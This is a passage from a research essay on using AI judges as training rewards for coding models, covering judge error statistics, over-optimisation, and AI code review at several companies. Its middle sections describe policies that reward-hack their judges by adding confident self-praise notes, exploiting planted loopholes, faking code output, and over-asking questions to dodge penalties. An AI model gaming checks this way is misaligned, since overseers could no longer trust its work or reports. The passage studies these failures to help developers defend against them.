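| Aggarwal and colleagues: the same, with reference answers | yes | yes | a 120-billion-parameter model's verdicts | 8.0 points |
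| Shum and colleagues: SWE-RM | same base model | no | results of running tests | 3.0 points over tests alone |

Aggarwal and colleagues trained a policy on 3,000 problems whose answers, often long expressions, are hard for a simple program to compare. Before training, the policy averaged 35.2% on five maths competitions. Training with the same model as judge raised this to 38.8%. A 32-billion-parameter judge with no special training raised it to 41.9%, and training that judge on the policy's answers raised it to 43.4%. Almost half of the total gain therefore required no stronger model. However, the same-model judge had an advantage over the policy because it reasoned at length before scoring, while the policy wrote its training answers without a long reasoning stage.

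Reference answers made the trained 32-billion-parameter judge about ten points more accurate, but the policy did no better, averaging 43.2%. This supports the view that a policy doesn't need all the information its judge has. The policy's physics score rose from 15.6% to 18.8%, although it had trained only on maths. A method that earns a reward on one problem can help with the next, unlike a fact about one capital. The competitions have few problems, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

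Aggarwal and colleagues trained their best judge on 18,774 examples from the policy's own answers, which a larger and stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, had labeled right or wrong. When they trained the judge on other models' answers instead, the policy ended up slightly worse than it did with the untrained judge. A developer might therefore need new labels as the policy changes, and a company training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to provide them.

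The study also tested general requests that have no correct answer. With the same 1.7-billion-parameter model as policy and judge, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark rose from 37.5% to 43.9%. But GPT-4o chose the winners, so some of that gain may reflect preferences that models share.

SWE-RM, the judge built by Shum and colleagues, reads the full record of a coding attempt and estimates the probability that it solved the task. The reward for a finished attempt is

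reward = test result (1 or 0) + judge's score (0 to 1)

The judge's scores can still distinguish between attempts when all eight pass the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of tasks, and the one trained on tests alone solved 51.8%. Three points is only 15 of the 500 tasks, but the combined reward also came first on four other coding benchmarks. On those four, a policy trained on the judge's scores alone did about as well as one trained on tests alone.

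The judge and the policy started from the same Qwen model, so the judge had no general advantage in ability. But it had been trained on coding attempts by Qwen and Claude models, with labels from running tests, and it could apply what it had learned to new attempts. This is a useful way to get more signal from tests, but it isn't evidence that models can supply the signal without them.

A judge that is good at choosing the best attempt can still be a bad training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two early judges that gave almost the same improvement when picking one attempt from several. Given one successful and one failed attempt, the first judge scored the successful one higher about 76% of the time, and the second did so about 67% of the time. The first judge's scores were also much closer to the true chance of success. Training went smoothly with the first judge but became unstable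 and collapsed with the second.

SWE-RM learned only to predict whether attempts pass tests, and the benchmarks that measured its benefit also used tests. Its labels don't teach it to prefer a shared date function to copied code. Teaching that preference would require labels that reflect it, such as maintainers' decisions about which patches to accept.

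## How much reviewer error training can tolerate

Maintainers disagree about which patches are good enough to merge, so a judge trained on their decisions would make mistakes. The harm depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether the policy can learn to cause them. A policy can improve despite many random errors, but if it finds a kind of bad patch that the judge accepts, training can ruin it even when the judge is usually right.

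### The threshold for random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when errors in the reward slow learning and when they reverse it. They describe a verifier with one number:

J = share of good outputs accepted − share of bad outputs accepted

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts half of everything, whatever its quality, has a J of 0. Under GRPO, the average advantage of good attempts exceeds that of bad ones by

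gap = J / standard deviation of the rewards

The standard deviation is positive whenever rewards vary, so the sign of J determines which way the policy moves. Training makes good attempts more likely when J is positive and bad attempts more likely when J is negative. When J is zero, training has no consistent direction.

Suppose two AI reviewers check patches from a policy that gets half of them right:

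| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Good patches accepted | 90% | 60% |
| Bad patches accepted | 30% | 65% |
| J | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Advantage gap between good and bad | +1.22 | −0.10 |
| Verdicts that are correct | 80% | 47.5% |

A perfect verifier would produce a gap of 2, so reviewer A would still improve the policy at a reasonable speed. Reviewer B would slowly make it worse.

The share of correct verdicts is a poor substitute for J because it depends on what fraction of patches are good. If 90% were good, reviewer B would be right 57.5% of the time and still train the policy in the wrong direction. A reviewer that accepted every patch would be right 90% of the time but provide no training signal.

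Judging a reviewer by J also makes it look less serious that nearly half of its rejections can become mistaken as a policy improves. In the earlier example, the reviewer still accepted 95% of good attempts and only 50% of bad ones, for a J of 0.45. If its mistakes are random, training still moves in the right direction.

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems. They used test suites as the true standard, then flipped verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training, and these are its averages over five runs after two passes through the data:

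| J | Good programs rejected | Bad programs accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The results fit the predicted threshold, but they don't establish the stronger claim in the paper's title, that a positive J affects only the rate of learning and not the final result. The runs with a J of 0.3 were still about five or six points behind the error-free run when training stopped. The theory also predicts that with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which many developers use, the policy settles at a level that depends on J, so errors reduce the final result as well as the speed.

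At the same J, accepting bad programs did more harm than rejecting good ones. The formula helps explain this. When few attempts succeed and the verifier accepts no bad ones, rewards are rare, so GRPO gives each rewarded attempt a large advantage. Late in training, the theory predicts that rejecting good outputs does more harm. Cutting the policy's remaining errors tenfold requires training about ten times as long if the verifier rejects some good outputs, but only about three times as long if it rejects none.

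All this assumes that each error is independent and that error rates depend only on whether the output is good. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that the arrangement of random errors matters too. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. When they reversed every test result in a randomly chosen 20% of groups of attempts, the model's average score stayed within one point of the 89.0 it reached without errors. Reversing a whole group turns each advantage into its negative, so the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Reversing results separately for only 10% of individual attempts lowered the model's peak score by about four points. These figures come from few runs, and the true losses could be larger.

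Models also differ in how much random error they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a Qwen model that lost under four points on a maths benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, even though J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with model judges, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 87.1, compared with 90.0 when it trained on real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 after 39 steps and then fell to 65.2, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. They did only one training run with each judge, but random errors would not normally make one score fall while the other rises.

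### Why a safe average can fail

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton saw the same pattern in RLHF. They trained policies against learned reward models and used a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for what people wanted. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on repairing rubrics, recounts that optimising the learned reward beyond a certain point lowered the gold score, an effect called over-optimisation. The learned reward was a useful guide to the policy's early outputs but became a poor one as training changed what the policy produced.

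J has the same limitation. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good patches for the shop's sales report and 5% of bad ones, so J is 0.85. Suppose each bad patch it accepts has a confident note saying the author checked every report. Training rewards the note, so the policy learns to attach it to every patch. The judge then accepts everything, J falls to 0, and the policy stops improving at fixing bugs. If the policy instead writes the note only when it hasn't fixed the bug, the judge accepts 100% of bad patches and 90% of good ones. J is then −0.10, and training eliminates the good patches.

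In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced both outcomes by training small models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was a polite opening, the model added it and kept doing the arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the word was associated with computer code, the model wrote a program and made up its output without running it, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Such collapses can happen even when the verifier accepts very few wrong answers at the start.

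A verifier that initially makes fewer errors can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues found that training levelled off with a verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low. Results were worse when the verifier accepted errors in only one direction, probably because a one-sided error consistently pushes the policy away from the right answer.

A bad average doesn't always prevent learning either. Another verifier rejected every answer in English, so its J was close to 0 at the start. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, then received correct rewards and learned the sums. Policies can often work around wrong rejections like this, but not when a judge rejects a whole category of correct answers, as happened with the capitals of former states.

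J can also fall without any trickery, because errors by stronger models are harder to catch, as Zhou and colleagues found. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge in that study caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. If it accepted 90% of right answers from both, its J would drop from 0.58 for the weak models to 0.07 for the strong ones.

### Which flaw a policy exploits first

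A judge can have many flaws that a policy never finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using model judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. They then tracked 14 kinds of response that contain no solution but that some judges accept. For each kind, they calculated before training

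expected rewards per step = attempts per step × share of attempts of that kind × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose the policy makes 256 attempts per step. If 4% of them have one kind of flaw and the judge accepts half of those, that flaw earns about 5.1 rewards per step. If 1% have another kind and the judge accepts 90% of those, that flaw earns about 2.3. The policy should exploit the more common flaw first, even though the judge is more likely to accept an attempt with the rarer one.

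Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the kind with the most expected rewards. Picking the kind that the judge accepted most often would have predicted the first exploit in six of those runs, and picking the policy's most common kind would have predicted it in two. Expected rewards also helped predict timing, since kinds with twice the expected rewards began to rise sharply in roughly half as many steps.

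A judge's accuracy on normal answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. One judge was correct on 97.9% of the policy's normal answers, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Another was correct on 93.3%, but a policy exploited it in only one of three runs.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the model had originally solved in only one or two of eight attempts. On these, the vulnerable judges at first accepted about a fifth of all attempts, so an accepted trick received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, so the same trick received only 0.7 to 0.8. This is a problem for developers who move to harder tasks to preserve the training signal, because training reinforces exploiting a judge's flaws most strongly on those tasks.

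But Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks. In 174,760 responses, the original model produced only 19 instances of the 14 kinds they were tracking, so they fine-tuned it on examples that included worthless responses, about a quarter of the data in most runs. The three runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation within 300 steps. In six further runs, they planted only two kinds, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and correctly predicted each time which one the policy would exploit first. The experiments are good evidence about which available flaw a policy will exploit, but they don't show how often policies discover flaws unaided. A larger policy in a longer run has more chances to discover them, and may find tricks outside the 14 kinds.

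The calculation predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a trick that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one.

### When the reward is a rubric

A rubric lets a judge reward qualities that can't be checked against a single right answer, but it also gives a policy subtler ways to exploit the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and medical tasks. One judge scored each response against a rubric. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a set format, a blessing or self-praise. Because the researchers knew which part of the reward was the bonus, they could see when the policy began to pursue it at the expense of the task.

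The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight combinations of task and feature, starting after 68 to 478 steps. That is later than Karpathy's guess that training against a model judge works for 10 or 20 steps, although the bonus here was large and deliberate. The model's score on an instruction-following benchmark rose from 31.7 to 33.3 after training without a bonus, but fell to 23.7 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

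The policy found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to appear in good responses. Early in training, four features were about as common in good responses as in bad ones, and the policy began exploiting these after 68 to 301 steps. The other two had roughly half the odds of appearing in good responses, and took 460 and 478 steps. These are only six runs, but Egashira and colleagues also found that training can amplify a rare trick if it tends to accompany correct answers. For code, this suggests that the biases to worry about are those that favor features resembling good engineering, such as thorough-looking comments.

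A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse work. In a medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of strong models using the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges of the same class preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. Those judges are also models with their own biases, but a disagreement that large suggests that the trained model met the listed criteria at the expense of something they left out. Applying the same rubric more accurately would not fix that.

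### A judge tuned on 15 cases

To make a judge match people's opinions, developers usually adjust it until it agrees with a set of human labels, but that agreement can be misleading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), Vansh Wahi, an engineer who ran automated systems for improving prompts, describes one of his judges, which rated code quality from 1 to 5. After being tuned on 15 directories of code that senior engineers had scored, it gave exactly the same score as the engineers on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 directories, it agreed with the reference scores only 51.9% of the time.

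The full set included the original 15 cases. If the judge still matched 12 of those, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. But the labels for those 39 came from another model, which Wahi had tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, so some of the drop may reflect errors in the labels. Fifteen cases are also too few to measure agreement well. A judge that truly agreed with people 60% of the time would match at least 12 of 15 about 9% of the time by luck, and repeated tuning makes a lucky result more likely.

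Rewriting the judge's instructions four times brought no improvement on the full set. Making the judge explain its reasons before giving a score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

Some of the judge's errors were systematic. It gave one service 4 out of 5 for robustness despite a memory leak that would eventually crash the service. An engineer gave the same code 1. The judge seems to have given too much weight to the code's tidy, conventional names. A policy trained on such scores could easily raise its reward by choosing such names, without making its software more reliable.

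### Remedies and the labels they need

Most remedies for judge error can remove known tricks without new human labels. Finding out whether a judge still reflects what people want usually does require them:

| Remedy | Fresh human labels needed? |
|---|---|
| Testing a judge on worthless answers before training | No, because every answer is wrong by design |
| Measuring J on the policy's real outputs | Yes, unless a reliable test exists |
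| Masking known flaws | No |
| Retraining the judge on discovered tricks | No |
| Retraining the judge on ordinary current outputs | Yes, unless tests or a stronger model can supply labels |
| Giving the judge reference answers | Only for tasks that have no trusted solution |
| Adding deterministic checks | No, but someone has to write the rules |

An audit before training can be small. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 sampled responses and 471 test problems, but their audit could find only tricks they already knew to look for. In a broader audit, people label a sample of real outputs and compare their labels with the judge's. With 100 good and 100 bad patches, the estimate of J for reviewer A has a margin of error of about 0.11, which is small enough to rule out a J near zero. But the same sample could easily miss a rare trick. If 1% of bad patches use the trick, there is a 37% chance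 that none of the 100 bad patches in the sample does. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, a trick used in 1% of attempts could spread during training if the judge nearly always accepted it. People should therefore also check the highest-scoring outputs, and repeat the check as the policy changes.

Blocking a single trick delays exploitation only briefly. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the trick the policy had exploited first, the policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Rejecting any response without a final answer in the required format should work better, since it would have blocked all 14 kinds of response. The policy could still learn to put a worthless answer in that format.

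Retraining the judge had a larger effect in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe. Researchers searched for inputs that fooled a judge, then trained it to reject them. Over ten runs, wrong acceptances during the policy's training fell from an average of 655 to 42. Training collapsed eight times with the original judge and never with the retrained judges. A new search still found tricks that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Nonsense inputs don't need a person to label them, but recognising that a plausible patch is poorly structured takes a person or a stronger model.

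Reference answers help a judge catch ordinary mistakes, but they don't make the judge hard to fool. The judges that Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited could all see the correct answer. The references may also be wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that faulty verifiers can often be fixed through engineering, while wrong reference answers are a persistent problem. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell steadily as researchers replaced more of the correct references with a model's own wrong answers. Rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked.

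Wahi let simple programmed rules overrule his AI reviewer because persuasive writing can't influence a deterministic check. The rules blocked or reversed 13 changes over about 50 rounds. He also planted test cases that a system could pass only by cheating, so a perfect score was a warning sign. But he says no such solution exists for a judge's poor ability to tell which faults are most serious.

Two further remedies act during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its work to a fixed list but can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that looks for suspicious changes in samples of a policy's outputs and scores from throughout a run. Its best version located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average, without seeing which part of the reward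 was the bonus. A developer could then stop the run and return to an earlier version of the policy, but would still have to repair the reward.

Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. Using it in one step in ten prevented most of the harm when training would otherwise have levelled off, but preventing a collapse required it in every second step. Their runs had 500 steps of 256 attempts each, so if the only trustworthy verifier is a person, checking one step in ten means reviewing 12,800 attempts. At ten minutes each, that is more than a year of full-time work.

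People would spend far less time checking the judge than acting as the judge. Labelling 200 outputs every 100 steps of a 500-step run would take about 170 hours and would show whether J was falling, but it would not guarantee a successful repair. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. For a quality such as maintainability, the accuracy of the labels is also limited by the reviewers' knowledge of the codebase, so a developer would need people who still understand the code well enough to notice what the judge misses.

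## What human signal remains when AI reviews AI-written code

Engineers learn a codebase partly by reviewing each other's changes. At some companies, AI systems now write much of the code and approve some of it without a person reading it, so engineers get less of this practice. Developers of coding models may also have fewer human reviews to train on.

### How far review has moved

Anthropic reports that its Claude models write about 80% of the code it merges (Clinton, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*) and about 90% of the code for Claude Code, its coding agent (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). The company's main repository took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. If a person spent ten minutes on each change, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or a full working day for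 about 625 people.

Company policy moved quickly too. When Anthropic launched an AI reviewer called Code Review in March 2026, it said that approving a pull request was "still a human call", as ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports. By October, the Claude Code team was merging low-risk changes with no human approval. Its process works roughly like this:

1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the first agent's work session.
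2. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding. A separate security review also runs. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge.
3. A classifier reads the change and decides how many people must approve it.
4. New behaviour usually reaches Anthropic's employees first, behind a switch that the team can turn off quickly.

@IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of Wang's post, gives the three levels of risk:

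| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch | None |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can still send a change to a human reviewer when its risk level doesn't require one. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author.

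From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert (undo) fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may not have fallen. A team that reverts 5% of 1,000 changes and then 3% of 2,000 goes from 50 reverts to 60. The share could also have fallen because many of the extra changes were small and safe. Still, the figures make it unlikely that the new process let through a lot of obviously broken code.

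In November 2026 Anthropic began offering customers a similar process, Claude Ship. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* describes its three parts. Code Review looks for problems, PR Steward fixes them, and Claude Approvals approves whatever the customer's written policy allows. Anthropic advises most customers to run Claude Approvals in an observe-only mode first.

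Other companies have made similar changes. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare uses up to seven specialised AI reviewers that approve clean code and block code with serious faults, according to its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). Clinton writes that the software company Intercom automatically approves 19% of its pull requests.

Meta's figures show why companies are automating code review. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that lines of code per human-submitted change grew by 105.9% in one year, and changes per developer by 51%. Together, these suggest about three times as much code per developer. They attribute over 80% of the increase to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within a day fell.

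Meta's automated system, RADAR, has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Meta reverts RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and they cause production incidents (failures in live services) a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that already look safe, such as removals of unused code, partly by using a risk score. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. In that case, the remaining 90% would cause incidents about a fourteenth as often as the flagged changes, even if AI review added nothing.

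### What fewer reverts can't show

When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Clinton says that each reviewing agent has a narrow task and so doesn't share the others' biases and blind spots. Narrow tasks probably prevent oversights caused by divided attention. But in Yue and Vance's trivia experiments, judges from different developers often rejected the same correct answers, so several copies of one model are unlikely to err independently.

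The AI reviewers aren't necessarily worse than the people they replace. Clinton estimates that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat site. The earlier process missed all of them, so catching a third would be a clear improvement.

Reverts are a better measure of sudden failures than of slow decline. Nobody has a reason to undo a change that copies the shop's date code, because the sales reports are still correct. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture long-term maintainability. @IT reports that the AI reviewer at Anthropic also discards findings that concern only style or tidiness. This saves time but removes one place where a gradual loss of quality might have shown up.

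Nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental model of the product, and the team thinks nobody needs one, because Claude can write an up-to-date explanation of any part within minutes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that practitioners are testing this claim. Such an explanation may be enough for an engineer who needs to change the code. It helps less in judging whether the team should have built the code differently, and a reward for good design would depend on that judgement.

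### OpenAI's measurements of its reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues measured how often pull request authors changed code after a comment from OpenAI's AI reviewer. Authors did so after 46% of comments when Codex, the company's coding agent, had written the whole pull request, and after 53% when people had written it. The reviewer may have raised more false alarms about AI-written code, or people may have cared less about improving code they hadn't written. Trębacz and colleagues consider the figures close enough to show that the reviewer works about equally well on both kinds of code.

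They also limited the reviewer's compute and measured how many known faults it still found. Performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. This may be because a model has more trouble recognising its own mistakes, or because faults in AI-written code are subtler. The test used only faults that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so it can't show how many faults both missed. The results are also a year old, and OpenAI's models have improved since.

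An author's response to a review comment is useful human feedback on the reviewer only if a person decides how to respond. At Anthropic, agents that write code tend to act on every minor comment, which adds rounds of review. A high acceptance rate would then show that the agent follows instructions, not that the comments were right. In one case, review and repair continued for more than 50 rounds overnight. About 59% of the code the reviewer repeatedly flagged had been there since the first round, so the reviewer was finding old faults a few at a time.

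OpenAI uses different checkers for training and for working engineers because the costs of a mistake differ. Trębacz and colleagues describe the value of commenting on an engineer's code as

chance the comment is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real fault would take 60 minutes to fix later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. During training, nobody has to stop work to check each comment, so the checker can be more sensitive.

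A policy learns to produce whatever its training checker accepts, including faulty code that the checker passes by mistake. If the same checker then reviewed the finished product, it could miss those same faults. This is another reason to keep the training checker separate from the deployed reviewer, and not to use the reviewer's verdicts as rewards, however many a company collects.

### What human reviewers still do

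Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. AI review was already routine there; 82% of survey respondents had used it themselves, and only 1% had no experience of it. Of the 322 who answered a question about how their role had changed, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed.

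That could make the remaining human judgement more valuable for training, because tests often miss problems with design and intent. But reviewers also described conditions that make careful judgement harder. They compared their present experience with the time before AI-assisted coding:

| Problem in review | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
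| The author couldn't explain or justify it | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to work faster | 42% | 13% |

In addition, 56% said review drained them more than before, and 62% said it felt less like a chance for mentoring. One interviewee described being "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

People who used AI review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who didn't, perhaps because reviewers with long queues are more likely to turn to AI. Even so, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse.

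A comment posted by a person may no longer contain that person's judgement. Of 996 respondents who described how they used AI in review, 46% generated comments and chose which to post, 39% edited them before posting, and 23% let AI post them automatically (respondents could give more than one answer). Choosing and editing comments still adds human judgement, but automatic posting adds very little. A developer who collected these comments as human feedback would also be collecting model opinions.

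In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 59.5% of surveyed reviewers said that when a change is AI-written, they ask for safeguards such as a human rationale, disclosure of AI use or a clear human owner. They want this information to decide how to review the change. Keeping a record of who did what could also help a developer later find the changes that people had thought about.

Some judgement has also moved from individual reviews into written instructions. In its guidance for customers, Anthropic tells a team's technical lead to write a review policy that distinguishes important faults from minor ones and lists what to skip. Like a rubric, the policy lets one person's judgement guide many AI reviews. It can also go out of date unless someone notices when it leads AI reviewers to reject a good change or allow a bad one.

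### Which human signals reach training

Companies seldom say which review data they use to train models. Augment Code, which makes coding tools, says that people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude's review comments feed Anthropic's tuning. Such ratings could improve the reviewer without affecting how Claude writes code. The table separates documented uses from the further question of whether a signal helps train a model to write code:

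| Human signal | Documented use | Used to train a model to write code? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' replies to a coding assistant | Training by the Qwen team | Yes |
| Users' responses to an agent's edits | Training by Cursor | Yes |
| Ratings of AI review comments | Tuning by Anthropic | Unknown |
| Reverts and incidents | Testing Anthropic's reviewer and predicting risk at Meta | Unknown |
| Checks on a sample of automated approvals | Auditing Anthropic's reviewers | Unknown |

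*The Verification Horizon* gives the fullest account of training on people's reactions. The Qwen team's recorded sessions between engineers and a coding assistant contained 535,737 exchanges. Excluding opening requests, a fifth of the engineers' replies were negative and very few were positive. Such rates depend on the users and on what counts as an objection. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study called SWE-chat, in which users pushed back in 44% of turns and only 44% of agent-produced code ended up in commits (saved changes to a project).

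Among the Qwen team's negative reactions, 56.6% concerned errors in carrying out the work and 21.1% concerned misunderstandings of the request. An engineer can notice these problems during the session, but is much less likely to object to copied date code that will cause trouble next year. Reactions therefore supply human judgement that tests may lack, especially about intent, but probably little about long-term structure.

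The Qwen model that labelled the reactions had to quote words from each reply as evidence and choose "neutral" when the meaning was unclear. This labelling keeps most of the human signal, because recognising "no, revert it" as a rejection is far easier than judging the code. The label is less certain when an engineer moves on, since he may be satisfied or may have decided to fix the problem himself.

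### Learning from a reaction to one response

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but a working session usually contains only one response to each request. The Qwen team therefore adapted Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from outputs labelled good or bad without comparing them in pairs. The team's version, span-level KTO, separately labels each span, meaning everything the assistant produced in response to one request. Training can then penalize a bad response in an otherwise good session without treating the whole session as a failure.

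The method first measures how training has changed the probability of a span:

span score = sum over its tokens of log(probability now / probability before training)

It then compares this score with a running average over all spans. Training raises the scores of spans that users liked and lowers the scores of those they disliked. For a disliked span, it tries to increase

1 / (1 + e^(β × (span score − average score)))

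For a liked span, the sign in front of β is reversed. The number β controls how strongly the value responds to a change in the score. If β is 1 and the average score is 0, a disliked span whose probability hasn't changed has a value of 0.50. Cutting its probability to a tenth raises the value to 0.91, and cutting it to a hundredth raises it only to 0.99. The training effect is therefore strongest at first and weakens once the model is unlikely to repeat the span. For neutral spans, the model learns to imitate the text.

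Discarding the disliked spans is simpler but worked badly. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, a model trained to imitate every span equally scored 41.8%. Discarding the disliked spans lowered this to 37.2%, perhaps because a response that annoyed an engineer can still contain much useful code. Giving those spans 80% of the normal weight raised the score to 44.4%, but giving them 50% lowered it to 35.1%. These erratic results suggest that adjusting the weights is an unreliable way to use the reactions.

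Span-level KTO did better than ordinary imitation on all five benchmarks the team tried, including these three:

| Benchmark | Imitating every span | Span-level KTO |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Aone-bench, an internal benchmark | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| OctoBench, on following instructions in code repositories | 62.3% | 67.4% |

On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, the score rose by 7.8 points. The comparison between KTO and imitation is informative because only KTO uses the reaction labels to decide what to encourage or discourage. The team compared the best saved version from each training method, which may make the exact gains less reliable. The largest gain came on a benchmark from the company whose engineers supplied the reactions, so it may not transfer fully to other workplaces.

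These are still large gains from feedback that engineers gave as they worked. They suggest that some human signal remains after people stop writing formal reviews. But SWE-bench measures whether code passes tests, so these results don't show that the model learned to write code that is easier to maintain.

### Live feedback and longer tasks

Jackson and colleagues tested their updates to Cursor's Composer on users. The updated model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often than the earlier version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are small, but they come from people doing their own work, not from a benchmark. The feedback is noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

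Composer also learned to avoid unfavourable reactions by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. A question can be the right response to a vague request, but the reward did not discourage Composer from asking too many, and its rate of editing fell sharply. The team noticed and changed the reward. Feedback from real users can therefore reinforce the wrong behaviour even without a model judge, because developers still have to choose how to turn behaviour into a numerical reward.

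As agents take on longer tasks, people will react less often. A user who replies every ten minutes gives 48 reactions in an eight-hour day, while one who returns every four hours gives two. Jackson and colleagues expect the rarer reactions to be clearer, since the user will be judging a finished result. But one reaction to four hours of work shows little about which decisions were good.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to give more specific feedback. The training system adds a short hint to the conversation where the model made a poor choice and records how the hint changes the probabilities of the next tokens. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. Cursor used this for several kinds of behaviour, including coding style and communication. For the shop's sales report, a developer could add a hint where the policy starts to copy the existing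 date function, telling it to call that function instead. This would teach the policy more than a low score for the whole patch, but a person or model must first recognise that copying was a mistake.

Cursor also needed many new tasks because Composer began solving most of its training problems. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for the previous version. For some, an agent removed a feature from a real codebase, and Composer had to rebuild it and pass the existing tests. These tasks reuse the judgement of whoever designed the feature and wrote its tests, and nobody has to review the new attempt.

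### Reverts and incidents as rewards

Production outcomes have an advantage over an AI reviewer's opinion because a broken service fails even if the reviewer approved the code. Anthropic already uses these outcomes to improve its reviewer. The Claude Code team collects changes that caused incidents or that it had to revert, and engineers who know the code confirm each bug and where it arose. The AI reviewer runs on this collection every day, and the team rescores it after any change to its instructions, tools or model.

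Two other practices at Anthropic produce human verdicts on AI reviews. Clinton says that people check a sample of automated approvals, weighted toward riskier changes. New AI reviewers also start in a trial mode in which people approve their comments. Developers could use these verdicts to train a model judge or to measure how often it accepts bad code. Either use would take far less human time than reviewing every change. However, neither practice is known to supply rewards for the models that write the code.

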